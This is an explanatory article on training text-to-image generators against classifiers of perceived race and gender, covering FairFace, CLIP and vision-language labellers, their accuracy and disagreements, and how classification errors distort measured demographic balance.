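# Using classifiers of perceived race and gender as training targets for image generators

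## Why image generators are trained against demographic classifiers

A text-to-image generator is a model that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Many prompts mention a person without describing their appearance. For example, "a photo of the face of an ecologist" does not specify race, gender or age, but viewers will perceive all three in the generated face. Across many pictures, the faces tend to show a narrow range of these traits.

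One remedy uses a second model, an attribute classifier, which scores an image for each category in a fixed list, such as five race labels. Developers use the classifier to label the people in the generator's output, compare the totals with a distribution they chose beforehand, and adjust the generator to reduce the difference. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this method and treats fairness as matching a chosen distribution.

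### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most generators in this line of research are diffusion models, which are trained on real images with captions. During training, a program adds random noise to each image in small steps, typically a thousand, until only static remains, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise present at any given step. To generate an image, the computer starts with random static. The network estimates the noise, a sampling rule removes part of it, and the cycle repeats until the picture is clean. A few dozen steps are usually enough.

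A separate network called a text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers. The denoising network takes those numbers as an extra input at every step, which steers the static towards a picture that fits the prompt. To save computation, most models denoise a compressed version of the image, then use a decoder to expand the result into pixels. Some newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, learn a direct path between static and image, but the overall procedure is the same.

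Because the starting static is random, the same prompt gives a different picture each time. In effect, each prompt has its own set of probabilities, which make some kinds of face common and others rare. These probabilities come from the training images but don't always match them. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work which found that Stable Diffusion exaggerates the links between gender and occupation in its training data.

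Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, towards a narrower aim. It doesn't have to change the whole model. Shen and colleagues got their best compromise between balance and image quality by changing only the text encoder, and they greatly reduced gender skew by training just five artificial "words" placed before the prompt. Other researchers train a small set of added weights and then merge them into the model, so making a picture takes no longer than before.

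### The skew in one recent model

*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, July 2026) measured the perceived race of people in images generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The test used 200 prompts, each naming an occupation, and 16 images per prompt, or 3,200 in all. FairFace, a widely used face classifier, labelled 56.6% of the faces White, 23.8% Latino, 10.4% Asian, 5.7% Indian and 3.4% Black. (Asian here means East or Southeast Asian, and Indian means South Asian. The percentages exclude the 4.4% of images in which the software found no face.) Single occupations could be more lopsided. For example, FairFace labelled 13 of the 16 ecologists White, two Latino and one Asian.

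A machine assigned these labels, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the direction of the skew is more reliable. Onoda and colleagues summarise each tally in a Fairness Score, which is 0 when every image falls in one category and 1 when all categories have equal shares. For five categories, they add up the distances between each share and 20%, divide by the largest possible total, and subtract the result from 1. FairFace's labels give a score of 0.494, and those of two other automatic labellers give 0.423 and 0.286 for the same images. The size of the skew varies considerably between labellers, but all three scores are far from balance.

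Skew also depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. According to two of the three labellers, the same model produced almost equal numbers of men and women overall for the occupation prompts. FLUX.1-dev, which the team also tested, produced 65% men for the occupation prompts and 91% women for a sample of neutral portrait prompts, again according to FairFace's labels. A developer who corrects the excess of women in the portraits may leave the excess of men in the occupation images unchanged, or make it worse.

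Shen and colleagues worry that images produced on this scale will spread a distorted picture of society and narrow the opportunities of minority groups. Onoda and colleagues make the more ordinary point that a user who asks for several pictures usually wants distinct options.

### Identity, perception and prediction

"Race" and "gender" each refer to several things that usually agree but sometimes don't, so the labels above need some care. In *The multiple dimensions of race*, the sociologist Wendy Roth (2016) distinguishes the race a person identifies with from the box they tick on a form, the race others take them to be, and their physical features, among other dimensions. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) brought this scheme into the study of algorithms in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, noting that the same person can be classified differently on different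 dimensions. For example, someone's own account of their race may not match their medical records or death certificate.

For image generators, it is useful to distinguish three kinds of race and gender labels. Self-identified labels are what people say of themselves, observer-perceived labels are what another person assigns from appearance, and machine-predicted labels are what a classifier outputs. "Perceived race" and "perceived gender" cover the last two, since both are based on appearance alone.

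A person's own racial identity, the race strangers perceive and the label derived from a classifier can all differ. For example, a hypothetical woman with Iranian parents might identify as Middle Eastern, while strangers often take her to be Latina. FairFace has a Middle Eastern category, but Onoda and colleagues use five race labels that do not include it, so they discard the score for that category and rescale the rest. Her resulting label might well be White.

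Cases of classifiers misgendering real people are well documented. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) tested commercial image-analysis services on 2,450 Instagram portraits whose owners had stated their gender in hashtags. One trans woman had written that someone in a shop called her "sir" after she had spent an hour getting ready. The services of Microsoft, IBM and Clarifai also misgendered her. Three services classified an agender person, who identifies with no gender, as male, and Amazon's classified them as female. Two systems gave different answers for Scheuerman himself, who is a man, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019).

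Human observers are also an inconsistent standard. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) cites evidence that the race people assign to a face depends partly on their own background, and that they agree more about the race of lighter-skinned people than of darker-skinned people.

A generated face belongs to nobody, so there is no self-identification for a classifier to get wrong. The classifier only has to predict how viewers would see the face. Perceived race is arguably the right thing to measure here, since a picture affects people through what they see in it. Hanna and colleagues list appearance-based judgements of race as suited to studying racial profiling and discrimination in public settings, and the same reasoning seems to apply to images. That reasoning does not settle whether the categories themselves are acceptable, or whether a classifier's labels are close enough to those of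 human viewers.

### Why training calls for an automatic labeller

Onoda and colleagues describe diversity as "a property of a set of samples, not of a single image". There is nothing wrong with one picture of a White ecologist, and a lack of diversity shows only when someone counts how many of the ecologists in a set of pictures look White.

A small batch of images for a single prompt gives little information about the generator's underlying probabilities, so an evaluator has to pool the results of many prompts, as in the 3,200-image test. If 3.4% of the faces for every prompt had the label Black, a batch of 16 would contain no such face about 57% of the time. Even if a generator produced all five categories in equal shares, roughly one batch in seven would be missing at least one of them.

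Training needs far more labels than testing. In the main experiments of Onoda and colleagues, each update to the generator used 256 new images, and a run had 360 updates, for a total of 92,160 images. The images cannot be labelled in advance, because each batch comes from the newly updated generator. A person who spent ten seconds labelling each face would need 256 hours for one run. The actual runs took about 40 minutes on 32 graphics processors (19 to 23 hours of processor time), which left six or seven seconds for each round of generating, labelling and updating.

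Classifiers are cheaper and faster than human labelling, and *HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also objects that human labelling is subjective. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the classifiers learned from photographs that people labelled. A classifier applies one set of human judgements consistently, which is useful for comparing two generators, but those judgements are still subjective.

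### Auditing, filtering and training

Demographic classifiers were in use for measuring bias before anyone trained a generator against them, and it helps to keep the uses apart.

In an audit, a classifier labels a generator's output and a researcher reports the totals. Chen and colleagues audited eight generators this way. Most looked fair on a neutral prompt but showed bias when the prompt included a descriptor such as "professional" or "aggressive". *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports a different kind of audit, from October 2026, which examined the effect of fine-tuning on PickScore, a model that predicts which images people will prefer. A classifier trained on FairFace data labelled faces before and after fine-tuning, and faces labelled non-white before were commonly labelled white after. The fine-tuning had no demographic aim, so the change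 could easily have gone unnoticed without an audit.

A filter acts on individual images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each finished picture and blocks it if it breaks the company's policies on matters such as violence or sexual content. This is a safety classifier and has nothing to do with demographics, but it shows how the arrangement works. When OpenAI tried prompts written to provoke violations, 1.09% of them still led one of its two new models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, to a violating picture that the safeguards missed. Each miss is one bad image, and the generator itself stays as it was. (OpenAI also uses classifiers to screen training data. That does shape the generator, but the screening happens before the generator has produced anything.)

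The third use is as a training target, where the generator changes in response to the measurement, so a classifier's mistakes have a different effect. Suppose a classifier tends to label White faces with a tan as Latino. In an audit, the reported Latino share would be too high, and a researcher who knew the error rate could correct for it. In training, the same mistake could change the images themselves. Giving more White faces a tan would raise the Latino count, and the generator may learn this more easily than it learns to produce faces that viewers would take to be Latino. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favours any change that improves the score. Onoda and colleagues call the general danger reward over-optimization, in which the score rises without a matching gain in what it is meant to measure.

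A classifier's counts are weak evidence about a generator trained against that classifier. Researchers need a held-out evaluator, which is a classifier, another model or a group of people that played no part in the training. Onoda and colleagues trained against labels from CLIP, a general model that scores how well an image matches a text, and used FairFace and a vision-language model as held-out evaluators. Both evaluators are models, and the team left human evaluation to future work.

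### The training loop

In each training cycle, a developer supplies a prompt that mentions a person without describing them, and the generator produces a batch of images, 16 in the experiments of Onoda and colleagues and in the example tallies above. The classifier rates every image against each category in its list. A formula then compares the batch with the target distribution, which is equal shares in most of this work, and gives higher scores to images from underrepresented categories. The update changes the generator's weights, either by direct fine-tuning, which passes the correction back through the classifier and the image-making steps, as Shen and colleagues do, or by reinforcement learning, which makes the higher-scoring images more likely to come up again, as Chen and colleagues do. An extra term usually penalises the generator for drifting far from its original behaviour. The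 next cycle uses a new prompt and the updated generator. After 360 updates in one run on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the share of images for the 200 occupation prompts that FairFace classified as White had fallen from 56.6% to 27.2%, and the share it classified as Black had risen from 3.4% to 8.4%.

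## What the classifiers measure

The fall from 56.6% to 27.2% is in the share of faces that FairFace labels White. Whether viewers would see the same change depends on how FairFace learned to apply that label. A classifier's labels reflect the photographs it was trained on, the people who labelled them, the categories they could choose from, and the calculation that turns an image into scores.

### FairFace

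Existing public collections of face photographs consisted mostly of White faces. For *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) assembled a more balanced collection of 108,501 images, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and trained a classifier on it. They used labels for 7,125 random faces to estimate the racial make-up of each country's photographs, then adjusted how many they took from each country. Once they had enough White faces, they stopped taking photographs from the United States and Europe. This evened out the categories, but it probably also means that faces in different categories tend to come from different places. A classifier could then learn to associate a category with a local hairstyle or style of photography as well as with facial features.

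Kärkkäinen and Joo started their label set from the categories of the US Census Bureau. They treated Latino as a race that people can judge from a face, although it often counts as an ethnicity. They separated Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian faces because these looked clearly distinct to them, and they dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few photographs of either. The seven resulting race labels are White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. The gender labels are male and female.

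Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled each face. The researchers kept a label if at least two workers chose it. If all three differed, three new workers labelled the face, and the researchers discarded the image if the new workers also disagreed. The researchers then trained a model on these labels, ran it on the whole collection, and rechecked by hand every image where the model's prediction differed from the workers' label.

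The single labels this procedure produces hide disagreement among workers. Suppose a face looks equally Latino and White, so each worker is equally likely to choose either label. Three workers choosing between two labels always produce a majority, so the face enters the dataset as simply Latino or simply White. Faces that divide workers more widely are left out altogether. The recheck catches only labels that conflict with a model's predictions, so it misses mistakes that the workers made consistently and the model therefore learned.

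The classifier is a ResNet-34, a fairly small standard network for recognising images. Separate software finds and crops the face, then the network gives each of the seven categories a score, and the scores add up to 1. If the network is well calibrated, a Latino score of 0.6 means that about 60% of similar faces in the training data had the Latino label. The classifier therefore predicts which of the seven categories a majority of those Mechanical Turk workers would have picked.

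### CLIP and yes-or-no questions

Onoda and colleagues trained their generators against CLIP because it scores the whole image and doesn't need to find a face first. To save time, they used only 10 denoising steps for training images, compared with 28 for test images, and face-detection software can fail on images this rough.

CLIP learned from images paired with text. It turns both into lists of numbers, or vectors, which point in similar directions when the text fits the image. Onoda and colleagues wrote six to eight phrases for each of five race categories, including "a photo of a Latino person" and "a portrait of a Hispanic face" for Latino. They averaged the vectors for each category's phrases into a single vector, and measured how closely the vector of a generated image aligned with each of the five. If *s* is the similarity for one category and γ is a scaling number that CLIP learned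 in its original training, the score is

score = exp(γ*s*) ÷ (the sum of exp(γ*s*) over all five categories).

The scaling magnifies small differences in similarity. If γ were 100, an image with a similarity of 0.25 to the Latino phrases and 0.24 to the White phrases would get a Latino score 2.7 times its White score.

FairFace's scores are based on labels that people chose from a list after looking at faces. CLIP's are based on the words that accompanied pictures, which are less closely tied to perception. For example, people who caption a photograph of a White person may seldom mention that the person is White, which would give CLIP less to learn from. CLIP's scores also depend on how the phrases are worded. One of the White phrases specifies "light-skinned" and one of the Black phrases "dark-skinned", so skin tone partly defines the categories.

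The team's third labeller is Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. It answers a separate question for each category, such as whether the person appears Latino, and the category's score is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". Because the questions are separate, one face can score highly on both White and Latino, which the other two methods rule out. The final label is still the category with the highest score.

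### Is perceived race one thing?

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow a way to judge such instruments from the social sciences. They separate a construct, the abstract thing to be measured, from its operationalization, the procedure used to measure it. One of their examples is COMPAS, a system that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but people can reoffend without being caught, and the police can arrest people who have done nothing. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms described in the literature on algorithmic fairness come from such mismatches between a construct and its operationalization.

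*Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) defines construct validity as the extent to which a measurement corresponds to the construct it is supposed to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) associates reliability with random errors, which make repeated measurements inconsistent, and validity with systematic ones. Once trained, a classifier gives the same image the same scores every time, but those scores can still be systematically wrong.

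Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven parts, which *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) summarizes. One of them, content validity, concerns whether there is a coherent understanding of the construct. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu argue that racial categories in computer vision lack this coherence because they refer to both geography and appearance. For example, some people in Northeast India have features that are more common in East Asia, so many viewers would put them in the East Asian category even though they belong in the South Asian one by geography.

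Defining the construct as perceived race removes part of this problem, since only appearance then counts. But the labels then depend on whose perception is used, and viewers in Lagos, Lima and Los Angeles may well sort the same faces differently. FairFace uses the perceptions of whichever Mechanical Turk workers took the labelling job.

### Do annotators and datasets agree?

Annotators seem to disagree about perceived race most in the categories where a labeller would be most useful for telling whether a generator produces anything besides White faces. Kärkkäinen and Joo don't report how often their three workers agreed, but Khan and Fu cite evidence from outside computer vision that observers are less consistent about people who are neither White nor Black, and that strangers often perceive Hispanic and Indigenous Americans inconsistently. Chen and colleagues, who relabelled FairFace images,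 found the lowest agreement between annotators for the Middle Eastern and Latino categories.

Convergent validity, another of the seven parts, requires a measurement to agree with other measurements of the same construct. Khan and Fu tested this for race labels by training a separate classifier on each of four face datasets that share the categories White, Black, East Asian and South Asian. Each classifier learns to label faces the way its dataset's annotators did, so comparing the four classifiers' labels for the same face shows whether "White" or "Black" means the same thing across the datasets.

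Khan and Fu concluded that each dataset encodes a substantially different racial system, even though the category names match, and that some categories are less consistent than others. They point out that very high agreement between classifiers could itself be a sign of stereotyping, if it means that every dataset contains the same narrow idea of what a group looks like. Among people whom an annotator had labelled White, for instance, the classifiers were most likely to agree about those with blond hair. Khan and Fu also found that some ethnic groups fall outside the category a straightforward reading would put them in.

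A generator's images may be split equally among categories according to one classifier but not according to another, even when both classifiers use the same category names.

### Accuracy on photographs

Accuracy in this field means the share of images for which a classifier's label matches the one human annotators chose. It does not measure whether the label matches how the people in the photographs identify.

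Gender is the easier case, although the early results were poor. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial gender classifiers on about 1,000 profile photographs of government officials, using skin colour in place of race. Kärkkäinen and Joo report that this study and a later one found that the services of Microsoft, IBM and Face++ did better on men than on women and on lighter faces than on darker ones.

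Kärkkäinen and Joo suspected that training data caused the accuracy gap publicised by *Gender Shades*, so they trained the same network on several datasets. The version trained on LFWA+, a collection of 13,000 mostly White faces from news photographs, labelled 97.4% of Black men correctly but only 43.2% of Black women. The version trained on FairFace, a larger and more balanced dataset, scored 95.8% and 91.7% for the same groups, which removed most of the gap. Across all combinations of race and gender, its accuracy ranged from 87.3% for East Asian men to 99.1% for Middle Eastern men.

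Sony's FHIBE dataset (2025), a successor, has labels supplied by the people photographed. These are the right labels for testing whether a classifier misgenders real people. For generated images, a better test would have many viewers label each image and would record their disagreements.

Race is much harder to classify. Kärkkäinen and Joo tested their classifier on 21,000 faces from three outside sources: tweets from France, Iraq, the Philippines and Venezuela, photographs from news outlets, and pictures of protests and other public events. Mechanical Turk workers again supplied the labels. The table gives the average accuracy over the three sources for a small version of the classifier, trained on 9,000 images, and for the full version.

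| Category | Trained on 9,000 images | Trained on all of FairFace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 88.5% | 92.8% |
| Black | 75.6% | 81.5% |
| East Asian | 64.1% | 76.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 54.4% | 74.2% |
| Indian | 53.1% | 61.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 31.5% | 37.6% |
| Latino | 28.1% | 24.7% |

The full classifier was right about 81.5% of all faces, but only 63.9% of non-White ones. Its accuracy on Latino faces was 24.7%, compared with 14% for random guessing among seven labels. The right-hand column shows that about ten times as much training data raised accuracy on Middle Eastern faces by 20 points, while accuracy on Latino faces fell slightly. If the classifier simply lacked examples, more of them should have helped. It is more likely that the Latino label doesn't correspond to a consistent set of visible features, or that workers didn't apply it consistently.

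Onoda and colleagues checked CLIP on labelled photographs before training with it. They chose their phrases using 250 FairFace photographs per category and tested them on another 500 per category. CLIP's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies for the five categories, was 76.7%. FairFace's own classifier scored 80.5% on the photographs in which the software detected a face, or 75.5% if the remaining photographs count as errors. FairFace's classifier had an advantage because the test photographs came from the same collection as its training data.

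CLIP was much less accurate for White faces than its average suggests. It correctly classified only 258 of 500 White faces (51.6%), compared with an average of about 83% for the other four categories. It labelled 212 of the 242 misclassified White faces as Latino. Onoda and colleagues therefore advise against drawing conclusions from CLIP's White or Latino counts alone.

The direction of these errors matters as much as their number. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with height. Ruler readings are sometimes a little high and sometimes a little low, so the average of many readings comes close to the true height. Averaging doesn't correct the heights on dating sites, because people overstate them, men more than women. CLIP's mistakes about White faces are also skewed in one direction, since nearly all of them assign the face to the same wrong category. They therefore distort the measured shares,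 and labelling more images will not cancel them out.

### Accuracy on generated images

Photographs are only a stand-in for generated portraits, which often have smoother skin and more even lighting than snapshots from Flickr. A classifier may therefore behave differently on generated portraits.

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct test with SpaFreq, a classifier they trained on 119,698 images, including over 90,000 photographs from FairFace and another public collection and about 20,000 portraits from eight image generators. Three vision-language models labeled the images by vote, and human annotators decided the labels where the vote was not clear enough. SpaFreq receives each image both as an ordinary picture and as a version that brings out edges and fine texture. Adding the second version raised its accuracy for race from 85.6% to 91.9% in their tests, so it evidently relies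 a good deal on fine detail. It is unknown whether viewers rely on the same detail.

The test set was 518 generated images, labelled by hand, with roughly equal numbers in each category. SpaFreq matched the human label for gender on 97.9% of them and for race on 92.3%. The same network trained only on FairFace photographs matched 87.2% for gender and 84.8% for race, which suggests that training on generated images helps.

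SpaFreq had a smaller advantage over FairFace's own classifier, which had also learned from photographs and scored 92.1% for gender and 90.9% for race on the same test. SpaFreq's lead was 30 of the 518 images for gender but only 7 for race, and a difference of 7 could easily be chance. The test also favoured SpaFreq, because the test images came from the same eight generators as its synthetic training images. SpaFreq might score lower on images from a new generator with a different visual style.

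Accuracy of 91% or 92% for race looks much better than FairFace's results on outside photographs, probably in part because generated portraits are easy to label. The benchmark's prompts ask for clear, often front-facing portraits of one person, and its filters remove faces that are partly hidden. Accuracy is also higher because the label set combines Latino and Middle Eastern faces in one category, so the classifier never has to tell them apart.

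Predictive validity here means whether the scores predict how people will see an image. Those 518 images provide some evidence that they do, for clear portraits and broad categories. But Shen and colleagues show examples in which a generator trained against a gender classifier produced faces that the classifier assigned to one gender but that look like the other to a human viewer. A classifier that is accurate on images from ordinary generators may therefore not be accurate on images from a generator trained against it.

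### Where the labellers disagree

When no one has labelled the images by hand, researchers can still check how well automatic labellers agree with each other. Onoda and colleagues compared CLIP, FairFace and Qwen2.5-VL using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For race, each pair scored between 0.37 and 0.45 on images from the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and between 0.49 and 0.56 on images generated after training. Such scores are usually considered moderate agreement at best.

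Most of the disagreement involves the Indian and Latino categories. All three labellers agree on only 14% to 26% of the images that FairFace labels Indian or Latino, compared with 53% to 80% of those it labels White, Black or Asian, depending on the category and on whether the images come from before or after training.

These two categories made up about 30% of the faces before training and 45% after it, according to FairFace. A large part of the measured improvement is therefore in the categories on which the labellers agree least. Agreement between the labellers rose overall and all three measured a more even distribution, so this doesn't make the improvement false. But the measured share of Latino or Indian faces depends heavily on the labeller.

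Gender labels agree much better than race labels, but the agreement can vary between generators. On images from FLUX.1-dev, CLIP's labels match FairFace's about 98% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL's more than 99% of the time. On images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, however, FairFace's labels give a gender split of about 59 to 41, while CLIP's and Qwen2.5-VL's give an almost even split.

### Merging the difficult categories

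Researchers usually combine unreliable categories. Shen and colleagues found that classifiers trained on FairFace's categories could not reliably distinguish some of them, and reduced the list to four. Chen and colleagues grouped Middle Eastern and Latino faces as "Others" because these categories had the lowest annotator agreement and classifier accuracy. Onoda and colleagues kept the Latino category but left out the Middle Eastern one.

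| Work | Race labels | What the labels cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shen and colleagues | White, Middle Eastern and Latino as one group; Asian; Black; Indian | Whether the first group contains any Middle Eastern or Latino faces |
| Chen and colleagues | White; Black; Asian; Indian; Others | Whether "Others" includes both Middle Eastern and Latino faces |
| Onoda and colleagues | White; Black; Asian; Indian; Latino | Whether there are any Middle Eastern faces, which count towards other groups |

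The choice of categories changes the apparent problem. FairFace labelled about 80% of the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium faces either White or Latino, and Shen and colleagues' list would put all of those in a single group. A generator could then reach equal shares by cutting that group to 25%, even if every face left in it looked White and none looked Latino or Middle Eastern.

Leaving a category out can move its faces into the remaining categories. Suppose FairFace gives a face a score of 0.6 for Middle Eastern, 0.25 for White and 0.15 for Latino. Dropping the first score and rescaling the others gives 0.625 for White and 0.375 for Latino. A face that scored highest as Middle Eastern now counts as White, with a score that suggests fairly high confidence.

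All three groups of researchers also combine East and Southeast Asian faces into one category. On the outside photographs, FairFace's accuracy was 37.6% for Southeast Asian faces alone and 88.3% for Asian faces as a whole. The merged figure is higher because mistaking a Filipino face for a Chinese one no longer counts as an error. With the categories merged, a generator could also meet its target for Asian faces without producing any that look Southeast Asian.

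Merging categories thus improves accuracy by reducing the distinctions the classifier makes, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can mask biases against particular groups. Accuracy figures from studies with different lists are also hard to compare, since 92% is easier to reach with five broad categories than with seven. Even before merging, FairFace has no label for Native Americans or Pacific Islanders, allows only one race label for a person of mixed background, and has no gender label for anyone who looks neither clearly male nor clearly female.

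## How classification errors distort the measured balance

When a classifier mislabels faces, the share of each group computed from its labels is wrong too. The size of the error depends on both the classifier and the faces the generator produces, so the same classifier can give nearly correct shares for one generator and very inaccurate shares for another.

### From mislabelled faces to wrong shares

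A confusion matrix is a table of how often faces in each true category receive each label. "True" here means the category that human viewers would assign. The measured shares follow from the matrix and the true shares:

measured share of *i* = the sum, over every category *j*, of (the rate at which faces in *j* receive label *i*) × (the true share of *j*).

In matrix notation this is **m** = **Cp**, where **p** lists the true shares, **C** is the confusion matrix and **m** lists the measured shares.

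In a two-category example from *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion with "A photo with the face of an individual". People who labelled the images by hand found women in 18.6% of them. CLIP correctly labels 99.8% of women and 97.5% of men, so the formula predicts a measured share of 0.998 × 18.6% + 0.025 × 81.4%, or about 20.6% women. The actual measured share was 20.3%. CLIP rarely mislabels men, but there were so many men that these errors noticeably inflated the count of women.

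Errors often make a skewed generator look more balanced than it is, because the larger group has more faces to misclassify. In another test, Teo and colleagues drew photographs at random from a labelled collection in which exactly 90% of the people had black hair. Using a classifier that was right about 88% of the time for people with and without black hair, they measured a share of 80.3%. When the true share was 50%, they measured 50.0%, because the errors in the two directions cancelled out.

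### What errors do to the Fairness Score

For *D* categories with shares *p*<sub>d</sub>, the Fairness Score is

F = 1 − (the sum over all *D* categories of |*p*<sub>d</sub> − 1/*D*|) ÷ (2(1 − 1/*D*)).

With five categories the divisor is 1.6, the largest possible sum. This occurs when every image falls in one category (0.8 for that category and 0.2 for each of the other four). Half of the sum before division is the share of images that would have to change category to make the shares equal.

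CLIP's results in the photograph test by Onoda and colleagues show how much errors can raise this score. Of the 500 White faces, CLIP labeled 258 White, 212 Latino and 30 Black, Asian or Indian. If a generator drew only White people and CLIP made mistakes at the same rates on its images, CLIP would label 51.6% of them White, 42.4% Latino and 6% one of the other three categories. The distances from 20% would be 0.316, 0.224 and a combined 0.54, for a total of 1.08. The score would be 1 − 1.08 ÷ 1.6 = 0.325, although the true score is 0.

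This calculation assumes that error rates are the same on generated images as on photographs, which is untested for CLIP's race labels, but it gives a useful baseline. With CLIP's labels, the generator FLUX.1-dev has a Fairness Score of 0.331, almost the same as the imaginary all-White generator. FairFace mislabels fewer White faces, so an all-White generator would score only about 0.21 with FairFace's labels, while FLUX.1-dev scores 0.387. FLUX.1-dev therefore probably draws some people who are not White, but this could not be determined from CLIP's score alone.

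Errors also distort scores at the top of the scale. Suppose CLIP mislabelled White faces at the rates above, with the 6% split evenly among the other three categories, and labelled everyone else correctly. For CLIP to report 20% in every category, the generator would have to draw about 39% White people, 4% Latino people and 19% each of Black, Asian and Indian people. The measured score would be 1, but the true score would be 0.77. CLIP does make other mistakes, so the real figures would differ. Still, a developer who trains a generator towards equal CLIP shares is probably training it towards an unequal mixture.

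### How large the errors are with accurate classifiers

Teo and colleagues tested earlier researchers' assumption that a reasonably accurate classifier would measure each group's share reasonably accurately. They needed generated images with reliable labels, so they collected about 9,000 from each of two face generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin are generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator that makes an image in one step. Four Mechanical Turk workers labelled each image, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

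The classifiers had average accuracies between 84% and 98.7%, but the measured shares were off by 5% to 17% for the two GANs and by 1.5% to 9% for Stable Diffusion. These are relative errors, which are larger numbers than the same errors in percentage points. In the worst case, on one of the GANs, the measured share of women was 53.2% when the true share was 64.2%. The best of the four gender classifiers tested on that GAN, with an accuracy of about 97%, gave 61.0%.

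Teo and colleagues point out that some published improvements in fairness, of between 0.3% and 2.4%, are smaller than these errors, and conclude that those results are in doubt. That conclusion seems a little too strong. If the same classifier measures two generators with the same error rates, much of the error affects both measurements equally. With two categories, the measured difference between the generators is the true difference multiplied by a constant, the sum of the classifier's accuracies on the two groups minus 1. For a gender classifier that is 98% accurate on both groups, the constant is 0.96, so the measured difference is 4% smaller than the true one but in the same direction.

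Their re-examination of one earlier method supports this. The method reduced the larger gender's share from 72.7% to 68.0% in the raw measurements, and from 73.8% to 69.0% after correction for the classifier's errors. The generator was more skewed than it appeared in the raw measurements, but the improvement was almost the same size. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of eight generators, makes a similar argument about a classifier of facial attractiveness, which was wrong about 22.7% of female faces but only 9.3% of male ones. The researchers compared each condition with a neutral baseline for the same group, so they expected these errors to have little effect on the shifts they reported.

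### Correcting the measured shares

If the error rates are known, a researcher can run the calculation backwards. Teo and colleagues call their version CLEAM, short for Classifier Error-Aware Measurement. For two categories, let *a* be the rate at which faces in a category correctly receive its label, and *b* the rate at which other faces wrongly receive it. Then

true share = (measured share − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*).

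For the 97% accurate classifier, *a* was 0.947 and *b* was 0.017. The measured 61.0% becomes (0.610 − 0.017) ÷ (0.947 − 0.017), or 63.8%, close to the true 64.2%. CLEAM averages the measured share over 30 batches of 400 images and also gives a range of plausible values. It reduced the average error from 8–10% to about 1% for the two GANs, and from 5.75% to 0.44% for Stable Diffusion.

The experiments cover only attributes with two categories. For race, the same approach requires solving one equation per category, which Teo and colleagues describe but did not test because they lacked labelled images. It would probably work less well for categories that look alike, because *a* − *b* would be small and dividing by it would magnify every other error. For example, CLIP gives the Latino label to 42% of White faces. If it also gave that label to 83% of Latino faces, which is about its average accuracy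 for the categories other than White, the divisor would be 0.41. An error of one percentage point in the measured share would then become an error of about 2.5 points in the corrected share.

CLEAM also relies on error rates measured on photographs. Teo and colleagues found similar rates on their hand-labelled generated images. One classifier, for example, recognised 94.7% of women in photographs and 94.0% of women in StyleGAN2's images. However, none of the three generators had been trained against a classifier.

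A classifier also has no single confusion matrix, because the matrix depends on whose labels count as the truth. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022), new Mechanical Turk workers relabelled 1,000 FairFace photographs as Black, White, or neither. Their labels matched the original FairFace labels only 76% of the time. One automatic classifier's accuracy in its worst category was 70% by the FairFace labels and 50% by the new ones. A correction based on one set of labels would therefore give different "true" shares from a correction based on the other.

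Later studies of race have tended to drop the difficult categories instead of correcting the shares. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) left out two race categories after examining FairFace's confusion matrix, keeping White, Black, Asian and Indian. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) also kept four, leaving out Middle Eastern and Latino because earlier studies had found that classifiers often confuse them with other categories. It tested three classifiers, including FairFace and CLIP, on 1,832 faces generated from prompts that specified race. These faces are probably mostly clear cases, because a generator told to draw a Black person may draw an unusually typical example. Classifiers have more trouble with the ambiguous faces that appear when a prompt doesn't specify race.

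Uncorrected errors matter most when an audit compares absolute shares with an outside benchmark. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label images from three generators and compared the totals with US census figures. If Gemini labelled too many faces as Hispanic, for instance, the audit would show an over-representation of Hispanic people caused by its labelling rather than by the generators.

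### Why training makes the problem worse

In an audit, the generator doesn't change, so the classifier's error rates stay constant and a researcher can estimate them. During training, the classifier's mistakes help determine which images the generator produces more often, as in the earlier example of White faces with a tan.

A White face that CLIP scores as Latino counts as much in training as a Latino face with the same score. Training can therefore favour faces near the boundary between categories that the classifier confuses, where its labels are least reliable.

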